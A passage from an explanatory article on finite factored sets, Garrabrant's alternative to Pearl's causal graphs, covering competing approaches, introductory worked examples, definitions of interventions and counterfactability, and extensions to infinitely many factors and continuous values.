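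Garrabrant largely agrees in published work. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that every variable in one of Pearl's structural causal models is also a function of independent background variables, and they describe factored space models as generalizing causal graphs. In 2021, however, Garrabrant had called the approach technically "quite unlike Pearl's". That description also has some merit, because once any function of the noise counts as a variable, there is no fixed list of nodes for arrows to join, so independence and order need new definitions. Histories provide these definitions, and the theorem shows that they give the right independences.

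Generalization seems the better description, with one qualification. The graph in which the switch controls the lamp translates into a factored space with separate factors for whether the lamp lights when the switch is on and whether it lights when the switch is off. The space therefore contains elements in which the lamp fails, and the switch is strictly before the lamp. But if the lamp never fails, those elements have probability zero, and the probabilities are not in general position. If the analyst leaves those elements out, the lamp and the switch become one variable again. So a factored space can represent a deterministic arrow from the switch to the lamp, but an analyst could not infer that arrow from data in which the two always agree.

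### Keeping the levels apart

Other researchers avoid the problem with causal abstraction, which gives each level its own causal model and uses a map to relate the detailed model to the coarse one. For the two bits, the detailed graph would have arrows from A and B to W, the coarse graph would have one arrow from M to W, and the map would add up the bits. Neither graph contains a deterministic relationship, but neither graph can express that the bits are independent of W given M, because this independence involves both levels.

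Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this division exists partly because no single graph can represent both levels properly. That is their view of a competing approach, and researchers also use causal abstraction to determine whether an intervention on a coarse variable, such as setting the temperature of a gas, corresponds to some intervention on the detailed ones. A criterion for independence does not determine this. Researchers have also used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, an application that interests Garrabrant and colleagues but that they don't develop.

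A different approach adds the deterministic relationships to a causal model as constraints. Blom, Bongers and Mooij did this in 2020 with causal constraints models, and Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock gave axioms for models with constraints in 2023. Garrabrant and colleagues object that both start from a fixed list of variables and provide no rule for reading off independences.

More recent work on inferring graphs from data mostly treats determinism as one of several ways faithfulness can fail. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that use time series, tests failures of faithfulness by making the effects along two causal paths nearly cancel. It leaves deterministic relationships and XOR to a future version.

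*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) avoids the problem in some cases by grouping related measurements into a single vector. In climate data, for example, neighbouring points on a grid have nearly identical values. Deterministic relationships within a vector may violate faithfulness among its components, but faithfulness can still hold among the vectors. Grouping also works for the two bits and their sum. If A, B and M form one vector, a single arrow from it to W fits the data, but the analyst can no longer ask whether W depends on the bits only through their sum.

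## Later explainers, interventions and infinite versions

Garrabrant's 2021 paper consists mostly of definitions and proofs, and readers soon began writing easier introductions. Others worked on two problems the paper leaves unfinished: how to represent an intervention and what happens to histories when there are infinitely many factors.

### Pictures, worked examples and a reformulation

*Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022), the most popular introduction by votes on the forum LessWrong, teaches through pictures and exercises. Its example is a set of eight shapes whose three factors are colour, form and fill. The reader finds a variable's history by working out which of these properties are needed to place any shape in the right part of the variable's partition.

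Kave, a LessWrong curator, pictured a factored set as a box with one dimension for each factor. In this picture, a variable's history is the set of dimensions that its parts don't fully span. For example, in a three-dimensional box, the two parts of "is it blue?" each span half of the colour dimension and all of the other two, so the history contains only colour.

kave found the pictures less helpful towards the end, where Wache turns to inference. Conditioning is also hard to draw, because the elements that remain may not form a box. If two coins match, for instance, what remains is two opposite corners of a square. Wache leaves out conditional orthogonality to keep things simple. The post also simplifies the fundamental theorem, omitting the condition that the independence must hold in every permitted distribution.

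In Wache's example of inference, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. The bits match 10% of the time whether the first bit, X, is 0 or 1, so X is before the second bit, Y. Wache goes further and concludes that X causes Y.

To convince sceptics, Wache adds V, the XOR of the bits, as a third node and considers graphs with a hidden cause W. If W causes both X and Y, with no arrow between them, then X is independent of Y and V given W. But Y and V together determine X, so W must determine X too. Wache treats such a W as the same variable as X, which leaves only the graph in which X causes Y.

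Pearl would reject that last step, because W could be the switch from the earlier example, with X as the lamp and Y as a slightly unreliable motor. We can infer from the data that X is before Y, but we can infer that X causes Y only if we count exact copies as one variable. kave also had doubts about the post's emphasis on causal inference over temporal inference, and this example supports those doubts.

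In *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, Kehrenberg (2022) rebuilds Pearl's standard graphs as factored sets. The collider example uses two bits, A and B, and a six-sided die, D. The output C is A XOR B unless the die shows 6, in which case C is 0. The factored set has 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 elements and three factors. The history of C contains all three factors, so A and B are strictly before C. A and B are orthogonal, as the graph A → C ← B implies.

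Now suppose we learn that C = 1. Kehrenberg checks whether the conditional history of A could be {A} alone. With the values in the order A, B, D, both (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) give C = 1. Taking A from the first and the rest from the second gives (1, 1, 1), where C = 0. So {A} fails the second condition in the definition of conditional history.

Kehrenberg fixes this by adding both B and D. The resulting set meets the conditions, but it isn't the smallest that does if C = 1. In that case the bits differ and the die shows anything from 1 to 5, whichever bit is the 1, so {A, B} is enough. The die matters if C = 0, because the bits can then differ only if it shows 6. The conditional history of each bit is therefore {A, B} if C = 1 and {A, B, D} if C = 0. The histories overlap in both cases, so A and B are not orthogonal given C.

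In a chain, by contrast, the middle variable separates the other two, as d-separation requires. Given the middle variable, the history of the first variable contains that variable's own factor and the noise in the middle one, while the history of the last contains only its own noise, so the two histories are disjoint.

Kehrenberg's examples start from a known structure, so they don't cover inference. Kehrenberg thought the rule for conditional histories felt more fundamental than d-separation, but still liked graphs for visualizing dependence and had little success drawing histories. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also said in a 2023 comment that he still thought in graphs.

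In two posts from July 2021, Daniel Filan gives examples of conditional orthogonality, whose definition Wache omits. Rohin Shah's newsletter summary compares the theory's aim with deep learning, in which a system learns for itself which features of the data matter. Shah warns that he interprets the results more freely than usual and that Garrabrant may not agree with his summary.

J Bostock's *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* (2024) and its sequel go from factored sets to graphs, the opposite direction from Kehrenberg. This requires choosing which partitions to draw as nodes. For example, if the set of four two-bit strings has the factors X and V, drawing X, Y and V gives X → Y ← V, while drawing only X and Y gives X → Y.

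Matthias Mayer's bachelor's thesis, *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (2023), replaces partitions with functions on a Cartesian product, the form that Garrabrant and colleagues used the following year. Mayer extends the two-bit and three-bit examples from XOR to the operation of any group, such as the addition modulo m that Peters and colleagues used for noise. The thesis also includes a proof that temporal inference is decidable, which answers the question Garrabrant left open and corrects the statement above that nobody seems to have published such a proof. Decidability does not imply that an efficient method exists.

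### Setting a variable

Pearl's better-known theory concerns interventions, which it represents with the do-operator. To find the effect of do(X = x), the analyst deletes the arrows into X, sets X to x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In Shah's example, the probability of rain is 66% given that the sidewalk is wet (0.27/0.41), but it stays at 30% if someone wets the sidewalk with a hose.

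In March 2022, Chris van Merwijk asked on LessWrong what the equivalent of "do" is for factored sets. An equivalent is hard to define because a partition has no incoming arrows to delete, and there may be several ways to change its value. Suppose the factors are two bits, X and Y, and both are 0. One can set X to 1 by changing only that factor, but one could set their XOR to 1 by changing either X or Y.

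Garrabrant gave a partial answer in the 2021 paper and returned to the subject in a November 2022 post, *Counterfactability*. A variable is counterfactable if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. To set such a variable, one changes those factors to match the new value and keeps all the others. If the factors are two bits, X and Y, each bit is counterfactable but their XOR, V, is not, because knowing that the bits differ doesn't reveal which one is 1. If the factors are instead X and V, V is counterfactable and Y is not.

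Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactual questions seem clear and others don't. A variable may be too coarse to specify everything that would change.

The ambiguity is often harmless. X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in the history of X are orthogonal to W. In the earlier example, M is the sum of two bits and W is the noisy sum. Setting M to 1 could mean setting the bits to 01 or 10, but W has the same probabilities either way. So M is counterfactable relative to W, though not relative to either bit. Similarly, one can sometimes predict the effect of heating a gas without specifying which particles speed up.

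Neither definition reproduces Pearl's operator. The wetness of the sidewalk isn't counterfactable, because its history includes rain and a wet sidewalk doesn't reveal whether it rained. Even when a variable is counterfactable, setting it can differ from applying "do". If a lamp and its switch are one partition, turning off the lamp also stops a motor wired to the switch, whereas do(lamp = off) in Pearl's graph leaves the motor running.

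Mayer's thesis offers another answer for factored sets that come from causal graphs. Mayer defines interventions on these sets and proves that they give the same probabilities as interventions on the graph. In the sidewalk example, one factor determines whether the sidewalk is wet if it rains, and another determines whether it is wet if it doesn't. Setting both to "yes" makes the sidewalk wet in any weather without changing the probability of rain.

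This method requires knowing which factors make up the sidewalk's own mechanism. The graph provides that information, but a factored set alone doesn't. With factors X and V, for example, an analyst who takes X as the parent of Y would set Y by changing V, while one who takes V as the parent would change X. So "do" has an equivalent for the nodes of a graph, but not for every partition.

### Infinitely many factors

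Garrabrant wants an infinite version mainly to handle continuous time. Pearl's inference depends on which variables are parents of which, but in continuous time there is another moment between any two, so no moment has an immediate predecessor. The factored-set relation "before" is more like being an ancestor than being a parent, so it doesn't require an immediate predecessor.

With infinitely many factors, a variable may have no smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose the elements are all the sets of natural numbers, and for each number n there is one factor, which is whether n is in the set. Adding or removing the number 7 can't change whether a set is finite or infinite, so the other factors are enough to determine that. The same is true of any other number. No factor belongs to all of these determining sets, so a smallest one would have to be empty, and an empty set of factors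 can't determine whether a set is finite.

Garrabrant considers three definitions of orthogonality that might replace the finite one. They give different results when one asks whether "finite or infinite?" is orthogonal to itself:

| Approach | X and Y are orthogonal if | "Finite or infinite?" is orthogonal to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint sets | One set of factors determines X, and another set, with no factor in common, determines Y | No |
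| Intersection | The factors common to every set that determines X include none of those common to every set that determines Y | Yes |
| Flattening | They are orthogonal after one merges the factors into finitely many groups | No |

Garrabrant suggests that the "yes" may be a feature, although it looks like a mistake because only a constant is orthogonal to itself in a finite factored set. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, if the factors are independent, any event that no finite number of them can affect has probability 0 or 1. The answer to "finite or infinite?" is therefore constant with probability 1, and a constant is independent of itself.

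Garrabrant still preferred flattening, conjecturing that it could satisfy all the rules of a compositional semigraphoid and that the other two approaches could not.

A second conjecture is that the fundamental theorem holds for any finite number of factors, even if each can take infinitely many values. Garrabrant expected it to fail with infinitely many factors. For example, a random set of natural numbers can have one factor for each number n, which determines whether n is included. The questions "is the set empty?" and "does the set contain every number?" both depend on every factor, so they should not be orthogonal. But they are independent in every permitted distribution. Because the factors are independent, the empty set can have positive probability only if the probability of including n approaches 0 as n grows, and the full set only if it approaches 1. At least one of the two sets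 therefore has probability zero, so the answer to the question about that set is constant with probability 1 and independent of the other answer.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor avoids both problems by restricting which partitions count as variables. Diffractor's *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021) covers compact metrizable spaces, where distance can be defined and every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. These spaces can have infinitely many factors, but only countably many. A partition is allowed only if treating each part as a single point gives a space in which any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A sequence within one part therefore can't converge to an element of another.

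The question "Finite or infinite?" breaks this rule. The sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on are all finite, but they converge to the infinite set of all natural numbers, because each number eventually appears and then stays in every later set.

The restriction also ensures that histories exist, because if every set in a shrinking sequence of sets of factors determines a variable, the factors common to all the sets determine it too. For any two elements s and t, each set in the sequence gives an element with the values of s on that set and the values of t elsewhere. These elements are all in the same part of the variable as s, and they converge to the element with the values of s on the common factors and the values of t elsewhere. By the restriction, this limit is also in that part, so the values on the other factors do not affect the variable.

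Diffractor proves that the semigraphoid rules carry over if one conditions only on closed sets, which contain the limits of their sequences. However, because of compactness, every allowed variable with finitely many values depends on only finitely many factors. The rule therefore also excludes Garrabrant's questions about the empty and full sets. A variable with infinitely many values, such as an infinite string of bits, can still have an infinite history.

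Diffractor proves only one direction of the fundamental theorem, that orthogonality implies independence. Garrabrant's proof of the other direction depends on factoring polynomials, and with infinitely many factors the polynomials become uncountable sums of infinite products. Diffractor also reports that Filan had independently extended all of Garrabrant's results, including both directions of the theorem, to countable sets. A countable set can have only finitely many factors, so Filan's result confirms part of Garrabrant's conjecture but doesn't cover continuous time.

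### Mayer's general theorems

Factors with continuous values cause a further difficulty, even if there are only two. Suppose learning Z leaves four possible points, at the corners of a rectangle. In a finite factored set, the two coordinates would be independent given Z. But with continuous values, each exact point has probability zero, and the relative probabilities of the corners depend on how much Z stretches the space around each one.

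Mayer built a counterexample along these lines. At one value of Z, the corners have probabilities of 16/63, 16/63, 16/63 and 15/63, so the coordinates are slightly dependent. The rule from the finite theory would wrongly classify them as orthogonal.

Mayer therefore defines histories in terms of probability. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that, given Z, determine the variable and are independent of the remaining factors. The definition ignores events of probability zero, since otherwise a smallest set might not exist. In *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* (2023), Mayer uses this definition to prove both directions of the theorem for any finite number of factors, whatever values they take. This settles Garrabrant's conjecture, although with a modified definition of history.

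The method doesn't extend directly to infinitely many factors, because the events with probability zero then depend on the distribution. For example, in an infinite series of coin flips, the proportion of heads approaches 50% with probability 1 if the coins are fair, but with probability zero if each coin has a 60% chance of heads. One could allow only variables with finite histories, but Mayer points out that this would rule out continuous time.

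Mayer's *A theory of structural independence* (2024) starts from a family of random elements that are independent under a distribution P. It considers only distributions that keep the elements independent and give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P. Two variables then have disjoint conditional histories, except on an event of probability zero, exactly when they are conditionally independent under all these distributions.

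This approach also resolves Garrabrant's two infinite examples. Under any P that makes the factors independent, "finite or infinite?" has the same answer with probability 1, so its history is empty. The same is true of at least one of the questions about the empty and full sets, so those questions are orthogonal after all. However, orthogonality now depends on which events have probability 0 under P, as well as on the factors.

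Mayer also applies the theorem to structural causal models and concludes that X must be an ancestor of Y in a general version of the two-bit example. This conclusion can hold only if the model excludes hidden common causes, such as the switch that controls both the lamp and the motor.

The practical value of the infinite versions is less clear. One reader of the 2023 theorem suggested that Mayer name a concrete problem it solves. Mayer commented that a direct application would need a variable with uncountably many values. An analyst might have good reason to assume one if, for example, real-valued measurements fell almost exactly on a diagonal line.
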